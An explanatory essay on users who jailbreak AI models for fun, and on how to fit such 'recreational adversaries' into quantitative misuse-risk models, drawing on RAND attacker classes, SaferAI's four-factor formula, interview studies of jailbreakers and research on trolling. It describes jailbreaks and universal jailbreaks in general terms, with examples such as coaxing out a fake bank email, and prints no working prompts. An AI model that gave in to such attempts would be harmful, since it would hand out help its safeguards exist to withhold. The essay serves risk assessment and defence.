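# People who attack AI models for fun, and how to count them in a risk assessment

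## How attackers enter a risk assessment of a deployed AI model

A recreational adversary is a user who tries to make an AI model break its rules because the attempt itself, or its audience, is the reward. Companies and researchers who assess the risks of AI models usually plan for an extortionist, thief or spy, who wants what the attack produces. They have built their methods around that kind of attacker, so readers need some background to see where a recreational adversary would fit.

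### What deployment changes

A developer deploys a model by opening it to people outside the company through an app, a website or an interface that other software can call. Before then, mostly employees and hired testers probe it for weaknesses. Afterwards, anyone with an account can try, and can try again after each failure.

RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, studied how to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. It points out that when many attackers of one type try, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the chance for any single operation. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a defence that fails on average once in a thousand tries, the chance of at least one success is about 1% after ten tries, 63%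 after a thousand, and 99% after five thousand. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and developers repair what they notice, so the formula can give a figure that is too high or too low.

Safeguards are the measures that stop a deployed model from giving harmful help. Suppose a user asks for a convincing fake email from a bank. The developer may have trained the model to refuse. It may also run a classifier, a separate program that screens messages and blocks the bad ones, and it may ban the account. A lot can hang on these measures. In the safety frameworks that large developers publish, as Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes them, a model that could enable extreme harm without further protection should go out only once the developer has put adequate safeguards around it. (The Forum is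 an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.)

A jailbreak is an input, or a way of writing inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. For example, a user might ask for a fake bank email, get a refusal, and then find a wording that produces it. That wording is a jailbreak, even though it may work for that email and nothing else. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful questions in a domain, so other people can reuse it. The user's wording would count as universal if it also got answers to nearly every other question about fraud and a stranger could copy it from a forum post.

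In a risk assessment, a threat actor is a type of attacker that the assessor describes by aims, skill and resources, such as a ten-person gang that locks companies' files and demands payment. Uplift is the increase in expected harm from making a model available. If fraudsters would take $10 million a year from a city's residents without the model and $12 million with it, the uplift is $2 million a year. The assessor has to compare the model with the tools people already have. The Frontier Model Forum gives search engines as an example, and reserves its frameworks for cases where the model adds risk beyond a "similarly effective alternative". Researchers also use "uplift" more narrowly, to mean how much better people do at a task with AI help than without it.

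### Four numbers multiplied together

Most estimates of these risks are still verbal. The Forum's report contrasts them with nuclear engineering, where assessors often have historical failure rates to start from. A group at the organisation SaferAI has tried to put figures on AI misuse anyway. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from a standard definition in risk management: risk is how often a harmful chain of events begins, times the probability that it runs to the end, times the harm if it does. For misuse they split the first of these terms in two, the number of people or groups who attack and the number of attempts each one makes. Their reason is that an AI model can act on the two separately. It can tempt more people into attacking, and it can let each of them attack faster. So the sum becomes:

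**expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success**

The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), applies this approach to computer crime. It presents nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, Murray and colleagues first estimate a baseline, the yearly harm if attackers got no useful help from AI, and then estimate how each of the four factors changes when attackers have an AI model of a given ability.

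The example they work through in full concerns gangs of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized firms, steal data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The baseline sum is short:

**10 gangs × 200 attempts a year × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year**

That is 2,000 attempts, of which about 128 succeed. What goes into each number is more instructive than the total.

Murray and colleagues assume that there are about 700 ransomware "affiliates" in the world, meaning crews that rent their malicious software from a larger operator, and that roughly 200 of these are ten-person gangs. They then keep the 40% that target firms of the right size, the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt data, and the 29% of those that get in through a flaw in a public-facing application, which leaves about ten gangs. The 0.064 is the product of the probabilities of nine steps in the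 attack, all of which must succeed. These include getting in (60%), running malicious code (50%), gaining administrator rights (70%) and moving across the network (65%). The damage figure is $650,000 for recovery plus $165,000 for ransom, since only 30% of victims pay and their average payment is $550,000.

The figure of 200 attempts a year took the most guesswork. Murray and colleagues made three estimates: 150 from working hours, 350 from past convictions and victim counts, and 400 from the number of attacks the gang would need to collect about twelve ransoms a year, enough to sustain itself and keep up morale. They settled on 200, giving most weight to the working hours. They then checked the whole model against the gang's income. The model gave about $210,000 in ransom per member before costs, which looked plausible beside the $30,000 salary they assumed for a Russian cyber professional.

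Because the four factors are multiplied together, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in the total. If an AI model raised each factor by a fifth, yearly harm would grow by a factor of 1.2 to the fourth power, or about 2.07, from about $102 million to about $212 million. The uplift would be about $110 million.

Errors also compound, and they are worst in the head counts. The baseline number of gangs ranges from 1 to 40, which moves the estimate from about $10 million a year to about $410 million when the other three factors are held fixed. When nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the ransomware model, they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of actors, than about probabilities. Language models standing in for experts came within 6% of the humans on average for probabilities, but gave figures up to 70% lower for quantities. The methodology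 paper reports one encouraging check. Murray and colleagues slipped three false values into a set of twelve that a reviewer was checking, and he objected to all three. But he was the only reviewer, and all twelve values were probabilities, so the check doesn't show whether he would have noticed a wrong count of criminals.

### Where the jailbreak goes

An "attempt" in the ransomware model is an attack on a company. The calculation leaves out attacks on the AI model itself, the kind a recreational adversary makes. Murray and colleagues assume that every threat actor already has full use of the model's dangerous abilities, either by bypassing a closed model's safeguards or by modifying a model with public weights. They acknowledge that this is a simplification. Robust safeguards would eliminate the harm from a given model, so the natural fix is to also multiply by the probability that a threat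 actor obtains unrestricted access. They left this probability out because even the best models remained open to jailbreaking, and they expect it to matter more as safeguards improve.

The multiplier applies only to the uplift, because gangs that can't get past the safeguards can still attack as they did before. In the hypothetical case above, if a gang had a one-in-four chance of getting full access, the expected uplift would fall from $110 million to about $27 million, and the baseline would stay at $102 million.

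This is one place where people who attack for fun could matter to the sum without ever harming anyone themselves. If one of them finds a universal jailbreak and posts it, the gang's one chance in four may rise towards certainty, at no cost to the gang. An assessor who estimated the multiplier from the gang's own skill would miss that. (A later section puts the population into a different kind of estimate, which works from the time an attacker must spend getting past safeguards.)

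### Attackers ranked by skill and money

To fill in the first factor, an assessor needs a list of possible attackers, usually ordered from weakest to strongest. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) puts novices at one end and "advanced persistent threat groups", skilled and patient teams that often work for states, at the other. Murray and colleagues take their attacker classes from RAND, which sorted hacking operations into five levels of "operational capacity". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a newer RAND report on protecting AI developers' research secrets, reprints and uses the same definitions.

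| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Who runs such operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Many hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Many individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority work |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
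| OC4 | 100, from a variety of professions | A year | $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

Attackers differ in funding, expertise, numbers, infrastructure and prior access. RAND acknowledges that it simplifies these differences by ranking attackers on a single scale, on which each class can do everything the classes below it can. The class titles ("amateur attempts", "cybercrime syndicates and insider threats") are only intuitive examples, and the definitions take precedence over them.

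The definitions leave out purpose, as OC3 shows most clearly. It groups a terrorist organisation, an extortion gang, an industrial spy and an employee with a grudge because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain, defending robustly against any of them takes a comparable investment. That grouping is sensible for a company guarding its weights, since a stolen copy is gone whatever the thief wanted it for. But RAND drew up the scale for theft, and its report expressly excludes misuse of a model through the ordinary customer interface, which is where most people who play with a chatbot will use it.

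The lowest class, OC1, has the same problem. It includes both novice actors, meaning people with little relevant expertise or money who intend serious harm, and students who want to make a chatbot swear. An assessor would want to know which of the two is attacking the model, but can't learn this from the class.

The scale also has no obvious place for someone with plenty of time and no budget. Time and money rise together from one class to the next, as they would for an employer paying staff. Someone who spends six months of evenings trying to break one model for fun, on a $20 subscription, is far above OC1 in hours and far below it in dollars. Murray and colleagues also note that the classes describe operations, though they go on to use them for actors. An experienced security professional attacking a model for fun on a Sunday could run an OC1 operation with much more than OC1 skill.

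In choosing what to include in their cyber models, Murray and colleagues list an attack's intent as a possible dimension, then drop it because they can determine it from the actor and the "vector", the type of attack. This is surely right for ransomware, since a gang that encrypts a firm's files and demands payment is after money. It works much less well for attacks on an AI model's safeguards, because a fraudster, a safety researcher and a bored teenager may all send the same message, and its content may not show which of them wrote it.

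Of the nine scenarios, the one involving amateurs, OC1 phishing, shows the largest proportional rise in risk with the AI of late 2025, but even these amateurs are after money. The developers' thresholds also focus on unskilled attackers, though the Frontier Model Forum reports an open question about how to treat help given to many novices, as opposed to help that lets one actor carry out a large attack. This is partly a question about the number of attackers, the part of the risk calculation on which the experts agreed least.

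The models therefore already include motive indirectly. The gang's 200 attempts a year depend partly on payroll and morale, and the check on the whole model was whether the crime paid well enough to be believable. Attempts per actor did not contribute most to the change that AI brought in any of the nine models, and the recorded reasons include the risk of detection by the police and a shortage of infrastructure. Someone who attacks a chat model for fun has no payroll, needs no servers and may not mind failing. It remains to work out which of the four factors change for that kind of attacker.

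## What makes an adversary recreational

Users are recreational adversaries if they deliberately seek a result that the model's rules forbid and do so for the attempt itself or for an audience, rather than to use the output. Someone who spends an evening coaxing a fake bank email out of a chatbot, shows friends a screenshot and does nothing else with it fits this definition. If the same person sends the email to strangers to get their passwords, that's fraud, even if they enjoyed getting the chatbot to write it.

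Posting a screenshot is using the output in a sense, so "using" here means relying on the output to work. A fraudster's email has to fool somebody, but a screenshot of one only has to prove that the safeguards failed, which a clumsy email does as well as a good one.

Security analysts have recognised this kind of attacker for years. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2022) lists "thrill-seekers", who attack for satisfaction, separately from criminals (money) and hacktivists (ideology). *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (Casey, 2015), a white paper for the chipmaker Intel, includes "personal satisfaction" among ten motives and compares it to children breaking into a building for the excitement of going where they aren't allowed. Yet personal satisfaction isn't the main motive of any of the 18 attacker types in Intel's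 library. The closest type is the "sensationalist", who wants notoriety.

### People who look alike from outside

Several other kinds of people also try to get past a model's refusals. They do it for different reasons, which affects what would make them give up.

| Who | What rewards them | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Recreational adversary | The attempt, or an audience for it | Boredom, or an audience that loses interest |
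| User annoyed by an unjustified refusal | The answer | Getting the answer, from this model or elsewhere |
| Paid tester | Wages | The end of the contract |
| Bounty hunter | Payment for a valid report | The end of the bounty |
| Protester | Pressure on a company or on public opinion | A change of policy |
| Fraudster | Victims' money | A cheaper way to steal |
| Novice actor | Serious harm to others | Failure to get help that works |

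The annoyed user is the easiest to miscount. A nurse asks about a dangerous dose, gets a refusal and rewords the question until the model answers. She got round the refusal deliberately, but she did it to get the information. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, asked British users whether they had ever tried to get something a chatbot had at first refused. The nurse would have to answer yes, so they also asked about motives, separating entertainment and testing boundaries from wanting the information.

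Paid testers do red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse collections of attack prompts, and whose reasons included wanting to fill technical and regulatory gaps. Such people may well enjoy the work. A tester who also attacks a rival's chatbot for fun after work is a recreational adversary during that time. Bounty hunters are similar to paid testers, except that they are paid by result, and some would do it without pay.

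Activists can be hard to tell from sensationalists, who want attention, because both seek publicity. The standards body OASIS (2025) lists them as separate types in its vocabulary for exchanging threat reports. According to a description in the OASIS mailing-list archive, they differ because sensationalists generally have no political goal and aren't using bad publicity to make the target change its behaviour.

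Fraudsters and novice actors need output that works. Instructions with a fatal mistake are useless to a novice actor, but a recreational adversary may never notice the mistake.

### Twenty-eight early attackers

The most detailed account of people who attack AI models for fun is *Summon a demon and bind it*, an interview study by Inie, Stray and Derczynski, first posted in 2023 and published in PLOS ONE in January 2025. The researchers interviewed 28 people by video call in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They contacted the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The group included employees of Microsoft and Google, several academics, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates. Only four of the twelve non-male practitioners the researchers approached agreed to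 talk.

Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from interviews instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand. They recorded 28 interviews, 1,603 minutes in total, and judged that number enough because the later interviews added little new. They marked more than 2,000 passages with 265 different labels and grouped the labels into 16 categories. They then worked out how the categories fitted together, for example which motives led people to attack models and how an online community shaped the way they did it.

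Curiosity and fun were the main motives. Most interviewees (defined in the study as more than 14) attacked models simply for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another described a trance of trial and error in which he would spend an hour or two on something he hadn't really meant to try. Most did it in their own time. Many (7 to 13 people) also worried about what would happen if nobody tested these systems in public, and many mentioned social credit, such as from a post that about 100,000 people saw.

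Not all of them fit the definition above. A few worked on company red teams, and one wanted such a job. Another wanted to show the public that OpenAI's chief executive did not have the technology under control, which is closer to protest than to play. Inie and colleagues mostly avoid head counts and explain that their method maps what people do and can't support statistical predictions. Fun was the top motive among these 28 people, but the study can't establish whether that holds for attackers in general.

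Inie and colleagues also describe the activity as non-malicious, but this is much more a result of their method than a finding. Their direct evidence is what interviewees said about themselves, and they concede that people were unlikely to admit to crimes. Recruitment had also already excluded most malicious attackers. Someone who steals with a jailbreak has good reason to keep it off Twitter, and so wouldn't have been among the most active posters or, probably, among the people those posters recommended.

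Inie and colleagues accept that people can use jailbreaks with or without malice, but they treat the activity they studied, "red teaming", as "inherently non-malicious", and add that a practice people didn't share openly wouldn't count. A malicious interviewee could never have refuted the claim that red teaming is non-malicious, because by definition his activity wouldn't have been red teaming.

A smaller worry about the analysis is that one of the people under study helped decide what the activity was. One interviewee joined the two original researchers to help label the interviews, and the acknowledgements include Stray, one of the three authors, among the 26 participants thanked by name. Qualitative researchers sometimes work this way, and an insider may catch things that outsiders miss. It's also telling that 26 of the 28 interviewees were happy to be named in print, since fraudsters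 would not have been.

The study is good evidence that some adults, many of them highly educated, will spend hours attacking a model when they have no use for its output. It can't show what share of all attackers they make up. These people can cause harm even without malice. One interviewee described a website that generated illustrated stories for children. He didn't attack it himself, but he explained its weakness to others who did, and the site began producing pictures of people being beheaded.

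### Hard cases

If a fraudster, a safety researcher and a bored teenager all use the same prompt to get a model to write a fake bank email, only the teenager is a recreational adversary. They differ in what they do next. The fraudster asks for two hundred variations, the researcher writes up the failure, and the teenager moves on to a sillier request.

A model answering a first message has none of this information. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, acknowledges that Claude typically can't verify who is asking. It tells Claude to weigh, among other things, the probability of harm "given a plausible set of reasons behind a request", which means guessing about everyone who might plausibly send the message.

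It makes more sense to classify attempts, or periods of activity, than to classify people for life, because a hobbyist may later sell a jailbreak. Something similar happened with early iPhones, where "jailbreaking" meant removing the maker's restrictions on the device. IntoMobile, relaying a Washington Post story, described a George Mason University student who began by jailbreaking iPhones for himself and his friends and came to earn $50,000 a year from it. Someone who took the same path with AI models would start as a recreational adversary and become a trader.

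Some people attack models for both fun and money. OASIS notes that its actor types aren't mutually exclusive, and Casey allows that someone who acts for personal satisfaction may also make a profit. A workable test is whether the person would continue if the money stopped. Their jailbreaks need to be considered separately, because one posted for fun in March is still available after the person starts charging in June.

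A teenager who makes a humiliating image of a classmate as a joke is harder to classify, but he falls outside the definition because he is using the output against someone. This is true even if he only wants a laugh from friends and sincerely says that he meant no harm, because the joke depends on the image recognizably showing the classmate. He would count as recreational if he had made an absurd picture of nobody in particular to show friends that the filter was useless.

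Inie and colleagues draw a distinction that helps here, between the actor, who writes the request, and the subject, who is on the receiving end of the output. When a chatbot produces something rude in a private window, actor and subject are the same person, and one interviewee saw no reason for anyone to care. The classmate never typed anything. The harm to her is done once the image goes round, whatever the motive was, and an assessor should count it as harm even if everyone involved was joking. (Users of Grok, the chatbot on the platform X, did something similar to strangers on a much larger scale, which a later section covers.)

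### Why motive belongs in a risk model

Murray and colleagues dropped intent as a separate dimension of their cyber models. According to Casey, Intel also left motives out of the list of attacker types it published in 2007, believing that defenders would do the same things whether an attacker wanted fame or money. When Intel's analysts began using the list to plan defences, they found that motive made a significant difference, and they added it.

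The argument for classifying people who attack AI models by motive assumes that motive predicts how many people try, how they respond when attacks take more effort or money, whether they publish what they find, and when they stop. If so, an assessor who treats every attacker as a would-be criminal will use the wrong numbers in the risk estimate.

Crime has to be profitable, so the supply of victims and money limits the number of criminals. People who attack models for fun don't face that limit, since anyone with an account and a free evening can take part. One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed used to set challenges of this kind for his friends and family. The pool of recreational attackers is plausibly larger than the pool of serious criminals, but surveys are needed to estimate how much larger.

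The premise about cost is easier to see with some algebra. Say an attempt costs *c* in time and fees and succeeds with probability *p*, and the output is worth *v*. A fraudster has reason to keep going while

***p* × *v* > *c***

A recreational adversary gets some enjoyment, *e*, from trying, whether or not the attempt succeeds, plus some satisfaction, *s*, from success. That person has reason to keep going while

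***e* + *p* × *s* > *c***

Suppose, as an invented example, that *c* is $5 and that *v* and *s* are both $50. Once better safeguards push the chance of success below 10%, the fraudster should quit. But if the recreational adversary gets $6 worth of fun out of each attempt, lowering *p* alone won't drive that person away, even if *p* reaches 0. A safeguard could therefore deter fraudsters without deterring hobbyists. In practice, *e* will change too, since a harder puzzle may be more fun for a while and a hopeless one is probably tedious.

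Casey observes that attackers who want notoriety have no need for secrecy and ignore targets that nobody will notice. An iPhone jailbreak developer told iDownloadBlog that he was motivated by reaching as many people as possible, and that charging for his work would make it much less interesting to everyone. A fraudster with a working jailbreak has reason to keep it secret, because a public post helps rivals and alerts the model's developer. Publication can increase risk by letting strangers copy the jailbreak, but it can also reduce risk by letting the developer repair the weakness. Many of the techniques that Inie and colleagues recorded had stopped working on the most popular models by the time they published, partly because the community was so open.

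Their study can't confirm that hobbyists usually publish, because they recruited people who did. They would have missed anyone who solved the puzzle and told nobody. Hobbyists who want an audience probably do publish, but it's less clear whether those who only want the puzzle do.

According to Casey, a spy with an ideological cause may work quietly for years, while a vandal "out for kicks" attacks intensely and soon loses interest. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) sorts the users of an older chatbot by motive, with testing, trolling and abuse as separate groups. Testers averaged 3.4 sessions and trolls 4.7, compared with 12.2 for people looking for friendship. Persistence varied with motive, but the gap between testers and trolls is small, and none of these people faced the safeguards of a current model.

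The overall case rests more on experience and common sense than on measurement. Casey reports what Intel's team concluded after months of working sessions, but doesn't compare forecasts that consider motive with forecasts that don't. The paper's only figure, a 60% cut in the time spent on risk management, is for defining threats concisely and consistently, not for considering motive.

### The objection from behaviour

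A sceptical engineer could reply that nobody can observe a motive, only behaviour, and that only a model's output does damage. OpenAI has partly rebuilt its safety training on similar reasoning. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that the company used to train models to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent, but users can easily disguise their intent. In their example, the older model o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question but refused a more suspicious wording of the same question.

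The newer method from Yuan and colleagues scores the answer. In training, each answer gets a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A severely unsafe answer therefore gets no reward, however innocent the request sounded. This made answers to ambiguous requests safer. Intent still matters in their approach, since the model should refuse a user who openly announces a plan to hurt people. Getting models to take stated intent into account is hard. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark that keeps the task fixed and varies the intent in the prompt, found models that looked safe on average but behaved inconsistently across versions of the same task.

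The engineer is mostly right about a safeguard that has to deal with one message at a time. But a risk estimate covers a whole population over a year, so it doesn't require knowing which user is which. It does have to account for what people do with the output, because the output does no damage by itself. Suppose 1,000 people get a model to write the fake bank email, and each fraudster among them steals an extra $500 with it. If ten of the 1,000 are fraudsters, the expected damage is $5 per email. If 300 are, it's $150. The emails are identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from who asked for them and why.

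A stronger version of the objection is that a developer with good logs could ignore motive and measure behaviour, such as how many attempts each account makes and how many banned users come back. This would probably predict next month's attacks better than any theory about what people want, provided the safeguards stayed the same. It works less well when the developer is about to change them. A fraudster and a hobbyist may have made the same forty attempts last month, but by the algebra above a much stronger safeguard would stop only one of them. The logs also cover only the developer's own service, so they don't show who posted a jailbreak on a forum or who sent the email.

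An assessor can check whether to model hobbyists separately from fraudsters by comparing how the two groups behave. If the supposed hobbyists leave at the same rate as the fraudsters after a price rise or a wave of bans, and publish no more often, there is no reason to separate them.

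## Fun, status and boredom as motives

There is little direct evidence on why people attack AI models for fun, but psychologists have studied a similar group, internet trolls, for more than a decade. *Trolls just want to have fun* (Buckels, Trapnell and Paulhus, 2014) defines trolling as deceptive, destructive or disruptive behaviour in a social setting online "with no apparent instrumental purpose". Like recreational adversaries, trolls don't need the result for anything, though they usually target people.

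Some researchers think trolls have a personality that most people don't have, while others think ordinary people troll when circumstances push them to. Which view a risk estimate adopts changes the size of two groups. The latent pool is everyone who would attack a model under some circumstances, and the active pool is everyone who attacks it in a given period, such as a week.

If only a certain type of person attacks AI models, the pool of potential attackers is small and stable, and much of it is active at any time. If circumstances can turn people into attackers, the pool is large and mostly inactive in an ordinary week, but the number of active attackers can grow suddenly. Either explanation could account for 50,000 of a hypothetical chatbot's 100 million users attacking it in an ordinary week.

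| | Attackers are a type of person | Circumstances make attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Latent pool | 100,000 | 20 million |
| Chance that a member attacks in an ordinary week | 50% | 0.25% |
| Active pool in an ordinary week | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Active pool in a week when that chance rises tenfold | 100,000 at most | 500,000 |
| Different people who attack over a year | 100,000 | About 2.4 million |

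The last row assumes that each week is independent. In the right-hand column, the share of the latent pool that attacks at least once in a year is then 1 − (1 − 0.0025)^52, or about 12%. A developer that permanently banned every attacker it saw in the first week would remove half the latent pool in the left-hand column and one person in 400 in the right-hand column. The developer couldn't tell from one week's logs which column applied, but it could tell from a year's count of different attackers, provided that banned users didn't come back under new names.

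### Trolling as a personality trait

Buckels and colleagues ran two online studies with 1,215 people in all. In the first, they paid 418 Americans 50 cents each on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to fill in personality questionnaires and say what they most enjoyed doing in comment sections. About 23 people (5.6%) chose trolling other users. Another 41.3% of the sample never commented, so those who chose trolling were nearly one in ten of the people who did comment.

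These trolls scored higher than the others on four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness) and sadism (pleasure in hurting others). The gaps were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation on each trait.

The 5.6% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of trolls among internet users. With a sample of this size, the margin of error runs from about 4% to 8%, and people who take surveys for 50 cents may not resemble other internet users. Some respondents, especially trolls, may have ticked "trolling other users" as a joke. The question also missed people who troll occasionally but prefer debating.

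The 797 participants in the second study were Canadian psychology students and paid online workers. The study included a four-statement trolling scale, with items such as "I have sent people to shock websites for the lulz". Sadism correlated with scores on this scale at .68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and remained the strongest predictor after Buckels and colleagues controlled for the other three traits. Overall sadism had no significant relationship with enjoying chat or debate, so sadists didn't just enjoy everything online more.

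The .68 is probably too high, because the two questionnaires overlap. The trolling scale asks whether people enjoy "griefing", or spoiling a game for other players, while the sadism scale asks whether they enjoy playing the villain in games and torturing other characters. *Troll story* (Volkmer, Gaube and colleagues, 2023) found a correlation of .48 among 1,026 German speakers and cites a pooled estimate of .52 from earlier research. A correlation of .52 means that sadism accounts for about 27% of the variation in trolling, which is a lot for a personality trait but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

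There is also some evidence about what trolls feel. *Internet Trolling and Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Trapnell and colleagues, 2018) reports two studies with 1,715 respondents in total. One group looked at photographs of physical and emotional suffering, then rated how much pain the people in them were in and how much pleasure they themselves got from looking. The other group did a moral judgement task. Trolling and sadism both predicted more pleasure and a tendency to play down the harm.

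Almost all of this evidence is self-reported. *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) checked self-reports against behaviour, using personality questionnaires and nearly 57,000 comments from 114 Reddit users. Users with darker personalities reported being uncivil more often, but none of the dark traits significantly predicted how toxic their comments were.

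The study had only 114 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect, and software that measures toxicity may miss a troll who writes politely. Still, people who said they often posted uncivil comments did write more toxic ones. For counting attackers, then, asking people what they've done is likely to work better than measuring how sadistic they are.

### Trolling as a response to circumstances

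In *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (2017), Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues tested the other explanation in an experiment with 667 paid Mechanical Turk workers. Everyone first had five minutes to answer 15 questions. Half the participants got easy questions and averaged 11.2 correct answers. The rest got much harder ones, averaged 1.9, and then learned that they had done worse than average. A mood questionnaire confirmed that the hard quiz had left people angrier and more tired.

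The participants then read a short political article and had to leave at least one comment below it. The first three comments already there were civil for half of the participants and trolling for the other half. Two raters who didn't know which group a comment came from judged whether it was a troll post. Trolling made up 35% of posts after an easy quiz and civil comments, 68% after a hard quiz and troll comments, and just under half when participants had only the hard quiz or only the troll comments.

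Cheng and colleagues defined trolling broadly, as the 35% rate under the best conditions shows. They counted irrelevant or offensive posts even if the writer hadn't meant to provoke anyone. The experiment is strong evidence that being in a bad mood and seeing other people's troll posts make ordinary people write worse comments, but weaker evidence about deliberate attempts to cause trouble.

Cheng and colleagues also analysed about 16.5 million comments that 865,248 users posted on CNN.com over nine months. Other users had flagged 3.5% of the comments for breaking the rules. Of the flagged comments, 26% came from people with no flags in any earlier discussion, which Cheng and colleagues took as a sign that ordinary users do much of the trolling.

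That inference needs some care, because even the most dedicated troll has a first flagged post. But the same figure limits how many offenders there were. About 149,000 posts make up 26% of the 571,662 that were flagged. Everyone who was ever flagged must have written at least one of those, so at most 149,000 people, or 17% of users, were flagged in the nine months. They averaged at least 3.8 flagged posts each. This looks like a mixture of persistent trolls and a larger number of people who misbehaved once or twice.

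Trolling also spread within discussions. When none of the first four posts in a thread was flagged, a fifth post by a newcomer was flagged about 2% of the time. That rose to 7% when one of the four was flagged and 49% when all four were. Subjects that make everyone angry could explain some of this, but the pattern held when Cheng and colleagues compared threads under the same article.

Cheng and colleagues then tested which information best predicted whether a post would be flagged, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The preceding posts in the discussion scored 0.74, the user's identity scored 0.66, and all the information together scored 0.78. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the personality explanation, because the researchers had first removed banned users, many of whom were obvious trolls.

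Not every unpleasant experience makes people want to troll. Volkmer and colleagues had participants play an online ball-tossing game in which computer-controlled players, presented as real people, either included them or almost never threw them the ball. Being left out had no overall effect on how much participants then said they wanted to troll. However, hardly anyone admitted to wanting to (the average answer was 1.18 on a scale from 1 to 5), and a questionnaire may miss an urge that people would act on in an open comment box.

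Both explanations seem to be partly right, so an assessor can divide the latent pool into a small core that attacks often and a large fringe that rarely does:

**active pool = core × core's weekly rate + fringe × fringe's weekly rate**

If the invented chatbot had a core of 40,000 people with a weekly attack rate of 50% and a fringe of 12 million with a rate of 0.25%, it would again have 50,000 attackers in an ordinary week. An event that raised the fringe's rate tenfold would increase the total to 320,000. Banning everyone who attacked in an ordinary week would cut the next week's total by only a fifth, to about 40,000, because the fringe would hardly shrink.

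### Boredom

Boredom could plausibly raise the fringe's rate. *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression* (Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues, 2021) reports nine studies of whether boredom makes people cruel. In the early studies, which were surveys, people who were often bored in everyday life reported more sadistic tendencies and more online trolling. A later study of schools, *I enjoy hurting my classmates* (Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues, 2023), found a correlation of .36 between being bored at school and sadistic behaviour there. It used reports from peers as well as from the 1,038 students themselves, which makes it less vulnerable to people misdescribing themselves.

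Surveys can't show whether boredom causes cruelty, so the 2021 paper also includes four experiments with 4,097 participants. Young (2022), in *People behave more sadistically when they're bored*, describes one of them. The researchers took away 129 people's phones and put each person in a cubicle to watch either 20 minutes of a waterfall or a documentary about the Alps. Beside the screen were three maggots in cups labelled with names, and a coffee grinder that seemed to shred maggots but had been modified not to hurt them. Thirteen people used the grinder, and 12 of them were watching the waterfall. If the two groups were about the same size, nearly one in five of the bored people used it, compared with about one in sixty of the others.

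In other experiments, participants watched boring or interesting videos and could change the payment that they thought a stranger would get. When they could either add money or take it away, boredom made only people high in sadism take more. When they could only take money away, boredom made people at every level of sadism take more, including the lowest.

Someone who is bored at a computer has plenty else to do, like the participants who had a choice. Boredom should therefore mostly prompt attacks from the small group who were already sadistic if the motive is cruelty, but it could draw attackers from a much larger group if the motive is novelty and excitement. In the last of their experiments, Pfattheicher and colleagues found that a desire for novelty and excitement explained the effect of boredom. A person can get both from beating a chatbot's filter without hurting anyone, so the scruples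 that restrained most bored people when a stranger's money was at stake may not restrain them here. This remains a guess, because none of the experiments offered participants a harmless rule to break.

### Anonymity and status

Some trolls go online because it's a good place to behave badly. *A functionalist approach to online trolling* (Nitschinsk, Tobin and Vanman, 2023) starts from the idea that people seek out surroundings that serve their goals. In the study, 515 Australian undergraduates read short scenes in which one stranger trolled another, for instance by sarcastically calling a teammate a hero after his mistake lost them a game. They said how acceptable this was, whether they had ever written anything similar, and what they liked about being anonymous online.

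Students who valued anonymity because it let them misbehave without consequences were more likely to have trolled. The correlation was .51, compared with .30 for sadism. In Nitschinsk and colleagues' statistical model, this motive accounted for just over half of the link between sadism and trolling, and a third of the link between psychopathy and trolling. But the researchers collected all the answers at one time, so people who troll may come to value anonymity afterwards, once they've found out how useful it is.

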